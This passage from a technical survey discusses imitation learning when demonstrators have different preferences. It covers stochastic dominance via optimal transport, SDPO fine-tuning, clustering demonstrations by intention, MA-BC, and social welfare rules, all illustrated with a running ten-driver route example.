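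An imitator in training will usually fail this check, so training also requires a measure of how far it falls short. Optimal transport provides one. It is the problem of turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty, given a penalty for each pair of points. Here each pair consists of a trip by the imitator and a trip from the pool. The penalty is zero if the imitator's trip is at least as good, and otherwise the amount by which it is worse. If the smallest total penalty is zero, every trip by the imitator is at least as good as the one it is paired with, so the imitator dominates the pool.

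Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, use a theorem showing that the sorted pairing always minimises the total penalty if the penalty is a convex function of the difference in reward. The hinge-shaped penalty used here is convex. For a type B driver and an imitator that always goes fast, the two best lines of the sorted lists pair the imitator's cost of 14 with the pool's cost of 6. The shortfall is 8 on two lines out of ten, or 1.6 on average. Wu and colleagues measure this shortfall as the area between the cumulative probabilities. Between costs of 6 and 14, the pool's cumulative probability is 20 percentage points higher than the imitator's, and 0.2 × 8 is also 1.6.

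The table shows both measures for several imitators, using 100 trips from each imitator and 100 from the pool. The pairs column gives the largest number of the imitator's trips that can be paired with pool trips they equal or beat.

| Imitator | Pairs, type A | Average shortfall, type A | Pairs, type B | Average shortfall, type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast every time | 100 | 0 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Slow every time | 20 | 6 | 100 | 0 |
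| Road (12, 5) every time | 20 | 1.2 | 80 | 1.28 |
| 80:20 mix, drawn once per trip | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 80:20 mix, drawn again halfway | 84 | 0.6 | 84 | 0.64 |
| Road (11, 1.5) every time | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The fifth row is a problem for behavioural cloning because a cloned policy chooses again at each junction. If it chooses at the start of each half of the journey, with the right probabilities, it still matches the average perfectly. But only 4% of trips are slow all the way, while 32% are half fast and half slow. A type B driver therefore gets a cost of 6 on only 4% of trips, compared with 20% in the pool. Type A drivers also lose, because only 64% of trips are fast all the way. To keep each group's share, the imitator has to choose one style for the whole trip.

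Counting pairs and adding up shortfalls can give different answers about which of two failing imitators is closer to passing. If an imitator's costs are 2, 4 and 6 and the pool's are 1, 3 and 5, pairing them in order leaves the imitator with the higher cost in all three pairs, with a total shortfall of 3. Pairing 2 with 3 and 4 with 5 gives it the lower cost in two pairs but leaves 6 against 1, for a total shortfall of 5. A developer who reports the number of pairs is counting failures regardless of their size.

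Training on sorted pairs is practical even for large models. Melnyk and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a set of good responses and a set of bad ones. They scored each response by how much more probable it was under the tuned model than under the original, and trained the model so that the good responses' scores would dominate the bad ones'. Each training step sorts both lists of scores, pairs them by rank, and holds the pairing fixed while adjusting the model to reduce any shortfall of a good score below its paired bad score. The tuned models were among the best of their size in 2024. However, the method treats the good responses as good for everyone, so it does not account for the separate preferences of a minority of annotators.

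Wu and colleagues use dominance to learn from a single expert. Their method infers a distribution for the reward of each action by comparing the whole distribution of the expert's total reward with the imitator's. The model draws a fresh reward independently at every step, so it doesn't represent several demonstrators who each keep the same preferences throughout. A type B driver, for example, has the same weights at every junction, so one cautious stretch of road makes another more likely.

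### Dominance for a range of reward functions

Farajzadeh and colleagues (2025) propose pluralistic stochastic dominance, in which the imitator's distribution of rewards should dominate the demonstrations' distribution for every reward function in a range. They use optimal transport to match the imitator's trajectories with demonstrations, and define the training objective over the matched pairs. They report theoretical and practical benefits.

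How much this requires depends heavily on the range. In the ten-driver example, a driver's weights matter only through how many minutes the driver would spend to avoid one unit of risk, which is 0.5 for type A and 10 for type B. If the fast and slow roads are the only ones and the range includes both types, only the 80:20 mix passes, and a developer could get the same result by drawing a demonstrator at random.

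If the road with features (11, 1.5) is also available, taking it every time passes the test for any driver whose rate is between 0.22 and 18, so a range from 0.5 to 10 lets the imitator make everyone better off. If the developer widens the range to all non-negative weights, it includes a driver who cares only about minutes. Because 80% of the pool's trips took 10 minutes, satisfying that driver requires 80% of the imitator's trips to take 10 minutes too. Satisfying a driver who cares only about risk requires the slow road on 20% of trips, so the imitator must return to the 80:20 mix.

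A wide range therefore makes the ten real people worse off to protect others who may not exist. A narrow range is riskier, because if the developer decides that type B's caution is a mistake and stops the range at a rate of 1, always taking the fast route passes every test. Setting the range serves the same purpose as diagnosing skill or values in other methods, and a developer has to defend it with the same kinds of evidence.

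Dominance does let the imitator correct some mistakes. If the lost driver's trip replaces one of the eight fast trips, copying the pool repeats the lost trip 10% of the time. The imitator can take either road instead, because both types of driver prefer both roads to getting lost. The fast road's share can then be anything from 70% to 80%.

But dominance doesn't rank 70% against 80%. Type A drivers want 80% and type B drivers want 70%, so neither policy dominates the other for both. *Beyond Expectations* identifies this as a general obstacle to using stochastic dominance in machine learning, because a partial order can't serve as a general criterion of what is optimal. A developer can use dominance to find which imitators are acceptable, but needs another rule to pick one.

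A developer who knows nothing about the weights can pair the imitator's trips with demonstrated trips by comparing their features directly. Rioux and colleagues define dominance on several measurements at once as the existence of a single pairing in which every sample is at least as good as its partner on every measurement. An imitator with such a pairing dominates the pool under all non-negative weights. This is much easier than Pareto-dominating every demonstration, because each of the imitator's trips only has to match or beat its own partner. The 80:20 mix meets this condition even though it is not better than any of the demonstrators.

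The pairing is harder to compute with several features, because sorting works only for a single number. Rioux and colleagues note that finding it with N samples on each side is a linear program in N² variables, so 1,000 trips on each side need a million variables. The sampling error can also shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d the number of features. At that rate, halving the error with six features would take 64 times as many trips. They add a term that favours spread-out pairings, which lets a fast method called the Sinkhorn algorithm find an approximate answer. The term also restores the usual rate of convergence, at which halving the error takes four times as many samples.

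Exact dominance is also a strict test for real data, since one unlucky trip can violate it. Rioux and colleagues therefore discuss "almost" dominance. For a single reward function, this uses an index that del Barrio and colleagues introduced in 2018. The index is the fraction of the total squared difference between the sorted lists that goes against dominance, so 0 means dominance and 1 means dominance in the opposite direction. For the (12, 5) road it is 0.2 for type A and 0.8 for type B. A developer who tolerated anything up to 0.25 would accept this road for type A, even though no type A driver would get a trip as good as their own demonstration. The tolerance therefore needs to be small, and a developer should compute the index separately for each group.

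Optimal transport was already common in imitation learning before anyone used it for dominance, but the older uses affect minorities differently. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes methods that find a transport plan between the learner's trajectories and the expert's, then use it to compute a reward for each state. Transport helps early in training, when the two distributions barely overlap, because it still measures how far the learner has to move. However, these methods usually penalize dissimilarity, even when the imitator differs by improving on the demonstration it is matched with. The one-sided penalty used for dominance is zero for such improvements.

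The survey recommends combining several demonstrations by methods such as the barycentre, a kind of average based on transport distance, because simply joining the datasets introduces noise. This is sensible if the demonstrators share an aim. But for the eight fast trips and two slow ones, with each route as a single point and squared distance as the measure, the weighted barycentre is (12, 5), which would lead the imitator towards a compromise that neither type demonstrated.

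### What a share is worth to the minority

The 80:20 mix gives type B drivers only limited protection, because they still face type A's route on 80% of trips. As with average matching, what a group gets depends on how many of the demonstrations it supplied, so a developer who recruits demonstrators also sets each group's share, whether or not they mean to.

The mix also gives more people a route they dislike. If the imitator always goes fast, only the two type B drivers out of ten are unhappy. With the 80:20 mix, an average of 1.6 type A drivers get the slow route and 1.6 type B drivers get the fast one, so 3.2 out of ten are unhappy. Most of the slow trips go to type A drivers, who don't want them. The mix gives each type B driver a one-in-five chance of a good trip, up from zero, but it also gives each type A driver a one-in-five chance of a bad one.

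This trade looks better if people can choose among several suggestions. A navigation system that draws five routes independently from the mix will include the slow one 67% of the time, and a type B driver can then take it. A system that always proposes the fast route, or always the (12, 5) compromise, will never offer the slow route. The same goes for a language model that shows a user several drafts. Proportional rules for comparison data, covered in a later section, serve a similar purpose.

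Choosing a car's route by lottery is hard to justify to a passenger who gets the wrong route, but easier if the imitator cannot tell who is in the car.

### Improving a policy from rankings

Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026) apply dominance to fine-tuning in a method called stochastically dominant preference optimization (SDPO). Several people rank a set of outputs drawn from a starting policy. The learner then looks for a new policy that dominates the starting one for every ranker, without seeing or estimating anyone's reward function.

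When only a person's ranking is known, dominance means that the new policy's expected reward is at least as high under every reward function consistent with that ranking. This is Hadar and Russell's theorem again, except that the ranking gives the order instead of the reward, and u can be any function that respects that order.

The learner may change its policy by moving probability from output y to output y′ if every ranker places y′ at least as high as y. Moving a probability of δ changes a ranker's expected reward by δ × (r(y′) − r(y)), which can't be negative if that ranker's reward function r agrees with the ranking. So no sequence of these moves lowers any ranker's expected reward.

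Suppose a cloned policy takes the fast route 60% of the time, the slow route 20%, and the (12, 5) road 10%, and gets lost the other 10%. One type A driver and one type B driver rank the four outputs.

| Output | Probability at the start | Type A's rank (cost) | Type B's rank (cost) | Probability after SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (10, 6) | 60% | 1 (13) | 3 (14) | 65% |
| Middle (12, 5) | 10% | 2 (14.5) | 2 (12.4) | 10% |
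| Slow (20, 1) | 20% | 3 (20.5) | 1 (6) | 25% |
| Lost (27, 6) | 10% | 4 (30) | 4 (17.4) | 0% |

SDPO sets its target by going through the rankers in a random order. For each ranker, it moves probability to their favourite output from any output that is worse under all the rankings. The 10% from the lost trips goes to the fast route if type A is first and to the slow route if type B is first, so each route gains 5 percentage points on average. Expected costs fall from 16.35 to 15.03 for type A and from 12.58 to 11.84 for type B. The learner then uses REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, to train the policy to make outputs more likely in proportion to their target probability.

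The choice of rankers affects who benefits. If all ten drivers submitted rankings, a type A driver would go first 80% of the time, so 8 of the 10 points would go to the fast route. Nobody would be worse off than under the starting policy, but the majority would get most of the improvement.

The rule is also stricter than dominance requires. For example, a new policy could take 10 points of probability from the middle road and 10 from lost trips, then give 10 to the fast route and 10 to the slow one. Type A drivers can view this as replacing the middle road with the fast route and lost trips with the slow route, while type B drivers can view it as replacing the middle road with the slow route and lost trips with the fast route. Each replacement is an improvement for the drivers in question, so the new policy dominates the old one for both types. SDPO's rule can't reach this policy because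 the two types never agree on where to move the middle road's probability.

### Two rankers and a simulated robot

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on Point Bot, a simulated task in which a robot crosses a two-dimensional space from a start to a goal. Two rankers both preferred short trajectories, but one was indifferent to certain grey regions and the other wanted to avoid them. They trained the starting policy by cloning demonstrations that reflected both preferences, and the learner had no access to those demonstrations afterwards.

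They compared SDPO with two other methods. Self-play preference optimization (SPO) also learns directly from the rankers' preferences, by having them judge pairs of the policy's own outputs. The idealised reward-model baseline receives both rankers' true reward functions, optimises a weighted combination of them, and adds a bonus for varied behaviour. In the table, gains are in standard deviations of the starting policy's reward, and the combined gain weights the two reward functions equally. Pairs are out of 100, with the new policy's outputs matched to the old policy's. Wins are how often a random output from the new policy beats a random one from the old.

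| Measure | SDPO | SPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, ranker 1 | 0.620 | 1.800 | 0.843 |
| Gain, ranker 2 | 0.438 | −0.223 | −0.404 |
| Combined gain | 1.090 | 1.772 | 0.549 |
| Pairs, ranker 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.0 |
| Pairs, ranker 2 | 98.8 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Wins, ranker 1 | 69.2% | 96.6% | 78.7% |
| Wins, ranker 2 | 72.1% | 40.8% | 36.2% |

Only SDPO improved results for both rankers. The reward-model baseline had each ranker's exact reward function but still left ranker 2 worse off than before training. Better estimates of people's rewards wouldn't have helped, because the harm came from adding the rewards together. The baseline's trajectories all converged on one style despite the bonus for variety. SPO kept both styles but seldom avoided the obstacles, whereas SDPO's trajectories covered both styles and a range of compromises between them.

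Farajzadeh and colleagues describe dominance as guaranteeing improvement under any social welfare function that never falls when an individual's reward rises. That is correct, because nobody's expected reward falls. But a policy that improves on the starting policy under every such function can still be far from the best policy under a particular one. Here SPO did better than SDPO on the sum of rewards, with a combined gain of 1.772 against 1.090, even though it sacrificed ranker 2.

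SDPO's win rates of about 70% are consistent with nearly perfect pairing. If the old policy's costs are 2, 4 and 6 and the new policy's are 1, 3 and 5, each cost in the sorted list falls by 1, yet a random new output beats a random old one only 67% of the time. Dominance requires only that no part of the distribution gets worse, so small improvements can satisfy it without producing a high win rate.

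Point Bot is a single simulated task with two rankers, whose rankings come from known reward functions. It shows that the method can avoid a loss that two reasonable alternatives cause. It is still unknown whether much of the improvement would remain with dozens of people, whose rankings may be careless or inconsistent.

### Where the rankings are opposed

More rankers would probably mean less improvement, because each one can veto a move. If rankings were independent and random, two rankers would agree on the order of two given outputs half the time, five would all agree 6% of the time, and ten would all agree 0.2% of the time. Real rankings agree much more often than that, since people share some preferences, such as not wanting to get lost. But two rankers with exactly opposite orders would block every move.

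Rankings also don't show how much anyone would gain or lose. Suppose a road with features (11, 4.2) becomes available. Its cost would be 13.1 for type A drivers, 0.1 more than the fast route, and 10.6 for type B drivers, down from 14. Type A drivers would lose about 1% of the difference between their better and worse original routes, while type B drivers would gain over 40% of theirs. SDPO won't move any probability from the fast route to this road, because type A ranks it lower. Allowing the move would require a social welfare function that specifies how much loss to one group a gain to another can justify.

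The two types have opposite preferences in the original choice between fast and slow, so SDPO does not change the probabilities. If the cloned policy starts with the 80:20 mix, type B drivers keep their 20%. If the developer has set the policy to always choose its most common action, it starts by taking the fast route every time, and SDPO cannot move it to the slow route because type A drivers prefer the fast one. Type B drivers then incur 14 on every trip, before and after fine-tuning, even though SDPO has made nobody worse off. If the policy had started by always going slow, SDPO would have kept type A drivers at 20.5.

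SDPO measures improvement from the starting policy, while pluralistic stochastic dominance measures it from the demonstrations. The two guarantees are the same only if the starting policy reproduces the pool of demonstrations, and a cloned policy often doesn't, as the journey with two halves showed. A developer who plans to use SDPO should therefore first compare the cloned policy with the demonstrations for each group, because any share that a minority has already lost may be impossible to recover.

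## Learning a separate policy for each kind of demonstrator

If the imitator can identify who is in the car, it can use one policy for type A drivers and another for type B, and give every driver the trip they demonstrated. The developer then has to sort the demonstrations by type of driver, and later choose a policy for each passenger.

### Grouping demonstrations by intention

Often the demonstrations carry no names. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, group them by the reward function that best explains each one. They use expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the label saying which group each demonstration belongs to. The developer picks the number of groups, and the learner starts with random reward weights for each group and a guess at each group's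 share of the demonstrations. It then repeats two steps:

1. For each demonstration, multiply each group's share by the probability that someone with that group's weights would take all the demonstrated actions. Rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives the probability that the demonstration belongs to each group.
2. Set each group's share to the average of these probabilities. Refit each group's reward weights by inverse reinforcement learning, counting each demonstration in proportion to its probability of belonging to the group.

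Suppose each of the ten drivers' records contains five choices between a fast and a slow road, all the same. The learner starts with two groups of equal size, one that goes fast 60% of the time and one that goes fast 40% of the time. It first assigns a type A record to the faster group with probability 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or 0.88. After refitting, the faster group goes fast 97% of the time and the slower group 35%. In the next round, the learner assigns every record to the right group with probability above 0.99.

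With only one choice per record, the same method cannot tell the two groups apart. The probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4 however often the learner repeats the steps, and two groups fit the data no better than one group that goes fast 80% of the time. Clustering needs records long enough to show that a person keeps choosing the same way.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the method on 12 paths across a small grid with puddles. One simulated expert avoided the puddles and another ignored them. The researchers allowed five groups, but the method learned only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies. They then recorded one person driving in a simulator in four styles, including a "Student" who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road and a "Demolition" driver who hit every car. Given a new recording of the student, the clustering method served the student's preferences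 better than a learner that pooled all the recordings or one that used only the new recording.

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, infer the number of groups from the data. Their learner takes each demonstration in turn and proposes a group for it. It proposes an existing group with a probability proportional to the number of other demonstrations in it, or a new group, with randomly drawn reward weights, with a probability proportional to a fixed constant. The demonstration moves if the proposed group explains it at least as well as its current group does. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to its likelihood under the proposed group divided by its likelihood under the current one. The learner then slightly adjusts each group's weights towards values that explain its demonstrations better, adding some noise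 so that it keeps exploring.

In a highway simulation with three kinds of driver, policies from this method fell short of the best possible by 0.35 on average. Learning from each demonstration separately fell short by 0.52. Expectation-maximisation fell short by 0.89 when Choi and Kim allowed it six groups, and by 4.53 when they limited it to the correct number, three. With that limit, it typically got stuck on a poor solution and found only 2.2 groups on average, so it merged drivers who wanted different things and did worse than not grouping them at all.

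### What has replaced the early methods

These methods suit small problems. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most work on multiple intentions handles only discrete states and doesn't extend to large continuous ones. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the order of these methods by grouping trajectories before learning any reward functions. They train a neural network to turn each trajectory into a vector, so that similar behaviour produces nearby vectors. They then link each trajectory to its nearest neighbours, look for tightly connected groups, and learn a reward function for each group. In tests with 3, 6 and 12 kinds of behaviour, their method outperformed an earlier deep-learning method without needing the number of groups in advance.

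Grouping demonstrators by behaviour does not show why they behave that way. Several lost drivers could form a group of their own, and inverse reinforcement learning would infer a reward function that favours the routes they took. So the developer still has to distinguish differences in values from differences in skill.

People may also not fall into groups. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives each person their own reward function, built by mixing a few shared patterns in different proportions. The method requires knowing who made each demonstration, but it can use other people's data to estimate what someone wants in states they have never visited. With 128 simulated users of a recommender system, the estimated rewards for unvisited states had a correlation of 0.78 with the true ones, against 0.35 for a method with four clusters and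 0.18 for learning each user separately. On a simulated highway, this method and clustering both reached 0.88. Tran and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on real behaviour.

All these methods assume that a demonstrator wants the same thing throughout a demonstration. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) drops that assumption and uses a small recurrent network to estimate the current intention at each step. From recordings of ten thirsty mice in a maze, the method recovered three intentions: seeking water, going home and exploring. It predicted new recordings better than an earlier switching model. On robot demonstrations, it found four phases, which the researchers call approach, grasp, carry and idle. A developer who mistook these phases for kinds of demonstrator would learn separate policies for parts of a task instead of for different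 people.

### Why pooled cloning can lose on every objective

Cloning the whole pool avoids the sorting problem, but the result can be worse on every objective than some other policy, however much data there is. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues put the margin at 1/(3(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. Their proof uses one state and three actions, with a reward for each of two objectives:

| Action | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
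|---|---|---|
| First expert's choice | 1 | 0 |
| Second expert's choice | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 5/6 | 5/6 |

No policy Pareto-dominates either expert, because the compromise scores 1/6 less than each expert on that expert's best objective. If each expert supplies half the data, the cloned policy takes each expert's action half the time and averages 1/2 on both objectives. Always compromising gives 5/6 on both, which is 1/3 more at every step. The discounted sum of these gaps is 1/(3(1 − γ)), or about 3.3 when γ is 0.9. More data only makes the learner's estimate of the 50:50 split more precise.

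The ten drivers can run into the same problem. The road that takes 11 minutes with a risk of 1.5 is both faster and less risky than their 80:20 mix, which averages 12 minutes and a risk of 5.

No expert in the proof demonstrates the compromise, so no learner could discover from the demonstrations that it is better. Picking one expert at random and following them to the end wouldn't help, since that also averages 1/2 on each objective. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues avoid the loss by learning a separate policy for each expert.

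In longer tasks, choosing again at every state does further damage. In Deep Sea Treasure, one of their test tasks, a submarine must trade the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach. A policy cloned from two experts, one who minimised time and one who maximised treasure, chose at random wherever the two disagreed, while the nearest policy on the Pareto front randomised at just one state, between two adjacent treasures.

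### Pooling where demonstrators agree

Training a separate policy on each expert's data avoids this failure but wastes data. Type A and type B drivers brake, steer and park in much the same way, yet each policy would have to learn these skills from its own group alone. In a task with discrete states, the data needed from each expert grows in proportion to the total number of states.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues give a structural reason to expect agreement. Suppose two policies are neighbours on the Pareto front, meaning that both are optimal for some weights on the objectives, and the best achievable outcomes for those weights are exactly those on the line between theirs. Both policies' actions are then optimal for those weights at every state, so changing the first policy into the second one state at a time never leaves the front. The front therefore contains very similar policies, though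 two particular demonstrators may not be similar.

Their algorithm, multi-output augmented behavioural cloning (MA-BC), needs to know which expert supplied each demonstration. It has three steps:

1. Find every state in which two experts took different actions.
2. Put the data from all the other states, whoever supplied it, into a common dataset.
3. For each expert, clone a policy from the common dataset plus all of that expert's own data.

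The policies for both types of driver then learn to steer from everyone's data, but each learns which way to turn at the fork from its own type's data. *Diverse Policies Recovering via Pointwise Mutual Information Weighted Imitation Learning* (Yang et al., 2025) starts from a similar observation, that a style often shows in only some state-action pairs, and gives those pairs more weight when cloning each style.

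The main theorem bounds how far expert i's cloned policy can fall short, on average over datasets:

ε = C × S / (e(1 − γ)²N) + D / (e(1 − γ)²Nᵢ)

S is the number of states where all the experts agree, and D is the number where they don't. N is the total number of state-action pairs in the data, Nᵢ is the number from expert i, and e is about 2.718. C is the largest ratio, over the agreed states, of how often expert i visits a state to how often that state appears in the pooled data. Each step's reward on each objective lies between 0 and 1.

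Suppose a driving task has 1,000 states, and the two types disagree in 20 of them. The developer has 50,000 state-action pairs, 80% of them from type A, and treats each type as one expert. With a discount factor of 0.9, the maximum return on an objective is 10. If both types visit the agreed states equally often, C is 1 and the bounds are as follows.

| Possible shortfall, out of 10 | Type A (40,000 pairs) | Type B (10,000 pairs) |
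|---|---|---|
| Cloned separately | 0.92 | 3.68 |
| MA-BC | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Type B benefits most because it uses four times as much data from other types as it supplies. Without that data, it would need about 46,000 pairs of its own to reach the same bound.

The benefit depends on both types visiting the same states. If there is an agreed state that only type B visits, C rises to 5 and type B's bound goes back to 3.68. This is a concern for the ten drivers because type A drivers never take the slow road, so they supply no data about it, even though they would probably steer along it just as type B drivers do.

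The proof compares each cloned policy with the policy of the expert it was cloned from. This comparison is more useful to a driver than knowing only that the policy is on the Pareto front, because type A's policy is also on the front and type B drivers don't want it. If a driver's weights on the objectives are non-negative and add up to 1, the bound also limits that driver's expected loss. With enough data, every expert therefore comes as close as desired to the own-demonstration benchmark.

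Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove that no other method that learns a policy for each expert from recorded data can do much better in general. They construct a task with one block of states that both experts visit and a private block for each. A correct action leads to a fresh state in the same block, and a wrong one ends all future reward. In rare states that never appear in the data, the learner can only guess between two actions. The resulting loss matches both terms of the bound up to a constant factor, with caps because a policy can't lose more than the total reward.

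### How the method performed

The researchers compared MA-BC with pooled and separate cloning on three grid tasks, running each 100 times. Pooled cloning never reached the Pareto front, however much data it had. Separate cloning and MA-BC both reached it, but MA-BC needed less data. In two of the tasks, the researchers also varied how often the agent started in a random place. As random starts became more frequent, the experts' paths overlapped more and MA-BC's advantage grew.

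In continuous tasks, two experts almost never visit exactly the same state. For a simulated drone with one fast expert and one energy-saving expert, the researchers therefore pooled data from nearby states if the actions were also close enough. A generous tolerance improved results when data were scarce but worsened them when there were more data, because it mixed in actions the expert wouldn't have taken. The theorems don't cover this version of the method. It also requires knowing how sharply each expert's actions change from one state to the next. The researchers calculated this from the experts' true controllers, but a developer with human demonstrators would have to estimate it.

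Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also adapt MA-BC to demonstrations that don't identify the expert. The learner finds the states where the data contain more than one action, and links two state-action pairs from these states whenever they appear in the same trajectory. For example, if someone turns left at one such junction and right at another, the learner links those two choices. It then attributes each connected set of choices to one expert. With three or more experts, this method requires that no two ever choose the same action at any of these states.

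This version is fragile with human demonstrators because it assumes that each expert always takes the same action in a given state. If a type A driver takes type B's turn by mistake at just one fork, that trip links the two sets, and the learner treats both types as one expert. Expectation-maximisation is less sensitive to such slips, since one odd choice in a long record only slightly changes the probability that the record belongs to a group. A slip also does less harm to MA-BC when demonstrations are labelled with names. The algorithm splits a state that it could have pooled, so it has less data to learn from in that state, but it doesn't mix the two types.

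### Sharing rewards instead of actions

Two drivers can act differently for similar reasons. In *Learning From Diverse Experts*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer a reward vector for each expert, with one number for each objective. They penalise differences between these vectors, which they call encouraging reward consensus, but each expert keeps their own preferences about how to trade off the objectives.

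For the ten drivers, the vector would describe how slow and how risky each stretch of road is. Type A's and type B's trips each give an estimate of this, and the penalty makes the two estimates more similar. The learner can then find a policy for preferences that nobody demonstrated. For example, a driver with cost weights of (0.5, 1.5) would incur a cost of 14 on the fast route and 11.5 on the slow one, so the slow route is better. With MA-BC, such a driver could only choose between the existing policies.

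Yang, Zhang and colleagues also train a network to predict the preferences behind unlabelled trajectories. They report that the method is competitive when preference labels are few or noisy, and comes close to expert performance when every trajectory is labelled.

The penalty makes sense if the experts agree about what each road is like and differ only in how much they care. But if type B drivers avoid the fast road because they handle high speeds badly, the road is riskier for them, and a penalty strong enough to force agreement would lead to an underestimate of that risk.

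### Deciding who gets which policy

If passengers can say which policy they want, the developer may not need to infer it. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) proposes a way to use two experts' datasets to learn a policy for any preference between objectives such as speed and energy efficiency. A passenger could then set the trade-off directly. The next section covers steerable models learned from anonymous comparisons, which offer a similar choice.

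Knowing the demonstrator's name may not be enough to choose the policy. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to get to the store safely one day and is rushing to a meeting the next. They therefore infer the demonstrator's intention from a new recording, using Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the recording belongs to each group. The imitator then averages the groups' reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, and follows the best policy for that average.

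If there is no recording of a new passenger, the probability of each type is its group's share. For the ten drivers, the averaged cost weights are again (0.84, 0.8), so the imitator takes the fast route. It switches to the slow route only when the probability that the passenger is type B exceeds 48%. Multiplying type B's weights by ten, which fits the same choices, would lower that threshold to 9%. So when the imitator is uncertain about the passenger's type, it again has to compare costs between people.

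The method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues sets the scale of each group's rewards by assuming that everyone chooses with the same precision. A group that chooses more consistently therefore gets larger reward weights and more influence over the average. Consistency is a poor reason to count someone's interests more, so a developer should choose the scale deliberately.

### Small groups and conflicts nobody recorded

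Clustering can absorb a small group into a larger one before the small group gets its own policy. When Choi and Kim's learner reassigns one of the two type B drivers, type A's group contains eight demonstrations and type B's contains one besides the driver's own. The driver is more likely to be assigned to type B than to type A only if type B's reward makes the driver's record more than eight times as probable as type A's reward does. A long, consistent record will easily meet this condition, but a short one may not.

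Even with names, MA-BC can pool a state by mistake. Suppose type A drivers take an unlit shortcut at a junction and type B drivers avoid it, and the junction accounts for one in every 1,000 of type B's state-action pairs. With 500 pairs from type B, there is a 61% chance that none of them includes the junction. The algorithm then finds only type A's choice, treats the junction as a state where the two types agree, and trains type B's policy to take the shortcut. With 5,000 pairs, the chance of missing the junction is below 1%.

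Separate cloning would have had no data for this junction and might have chosen the right road by chance, whereas MA-BC takes the wrong road every time. The minority is more exposed to this mistake because it supplies less data. The theorem's bound weights such errors by how often the expert visits the state, so a rare junction adds little to the bound even if type B drivers care a great deal about it.

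Sheebaelhamd and colleagues saw this happen in Deep Sea Treasure. With five trajectories from each expert, the policy for the time-minimising expert borrowed actions above four cells, and these actions led away from the nearest treasure. With 50 trajectories from each, the expert's own data contradicted the borrowed actions in three of those places, and the algorithm corrected them. The algorithm doesn't correct errors as neatly in continuous tasks, because the data rarely contain an exact contradiction.

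Tran and colleagues' shared patterns have a related limit. If only type A drivers ever pass through a junction, an imitator can't learn from the data how type B's preferences differ there. In one experiment, the researchers deleted data from the people who were most informative about a particular difference in preferences. Errors about that difference grew more than when they deleted the same amount of data from other people. A dataset can therefore contain many demonstrations and still have a serious gap. Before deployment, a developer could list the states where type B's policy relies entirely on type A's data and ask some type B drivers what they would do in the most important ones.

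### When one behaviour has to serve everyone

Using separate policies assumes that a trip affects only the person who chose it. If all ten drivers take the same bus, knowing who is on board doesn't help, because the bus can take only one route. Separate cars can also affect other people. On a narrow road, a cautious type B car holds up the type A cars behind it, and cyclists may bear some of the risk that a type A driver accepts.

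Giving each demonstrator a separate policy can also mean serving someone who wants to do harm. In the 2011 simulator experiment, a policy that suits the "Demolition" driver hits every car it meets. Pooling the demonstrations would dilute that preference. With separate policies, the developer therefore needs limits that apply to all of them, and the demonstrators may disagree about those limits just as they disagree about time and risk. On the bus, someone also has to decide how much each type should give up.

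## Choosing a trade-off when someone must lose

Suppose the ten drivers are now passengers on one bus, and only the fast and slow roads are open. The developer must choose p, the share of trips on which the bus takes the fast road. As before, the expected cost is 20.5 − 7.5p for a type A passenger and 6 + 8p for a type B passenger, so any change in p helps one type and hurts the other. To choose p, the developer needs a social welfare function, which combines everyone's rewards into one number.

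### Four answers for one bus

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of everyone's rewards, which here means minimising the total cost. The total is 8 × 13 + 2 × 14 = 132 if the bus always takes the fast road and 8 × 20.5 + 2 × 6 = 176 if it always takes the slow one. Any mixture of the two roads gives a total in between, so the rule chooses the fast road every time.

The egalitarian rule maximises the reward of whoever is worst off. Applied to the costs as they stand, it minimises the higher of the two types' expected costs. This happens when the two are equal, at p = 14.5/15.5, so the bus takes the fast road on about 94% of trips and everyone's expected cost is 13.5. But a developer could equally apply the rule to each person's loss relative to their own demonstration. Type A loses 7.5(1 − p) and type B loses 8p, and the larger loss is smallest when the bus takes the fast road on 48% of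 trips.

The Nash bargaining rule maximises the product of everyone's gains over a fallback, which is what happens if people can't agree. If the fallback is each person's worse road, type A gains 7.5p and type B gains 8(1 − p). With eight people of type A and two of type B, the product is highest at p = 0.8. The choice of fallback matters a good deal. If failing to agree meant getting lost, with a loss of 30 for type A and 17.4 for type B, p would be 0.89.

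| Rule | Trips on the fast road | Cost to type A | Cost to type B | Trips on the fast road if B's costs are multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | 100% | 13 | 14 | 0% |
| Lowest highest cost | 94% | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0% |
| Smallest worst loss against own demonstration | 48% | 16.9 | 9.9 | 19% |
| Nash bargaining from the worse road | 80% | 14.5 | 12.4 | 80% |

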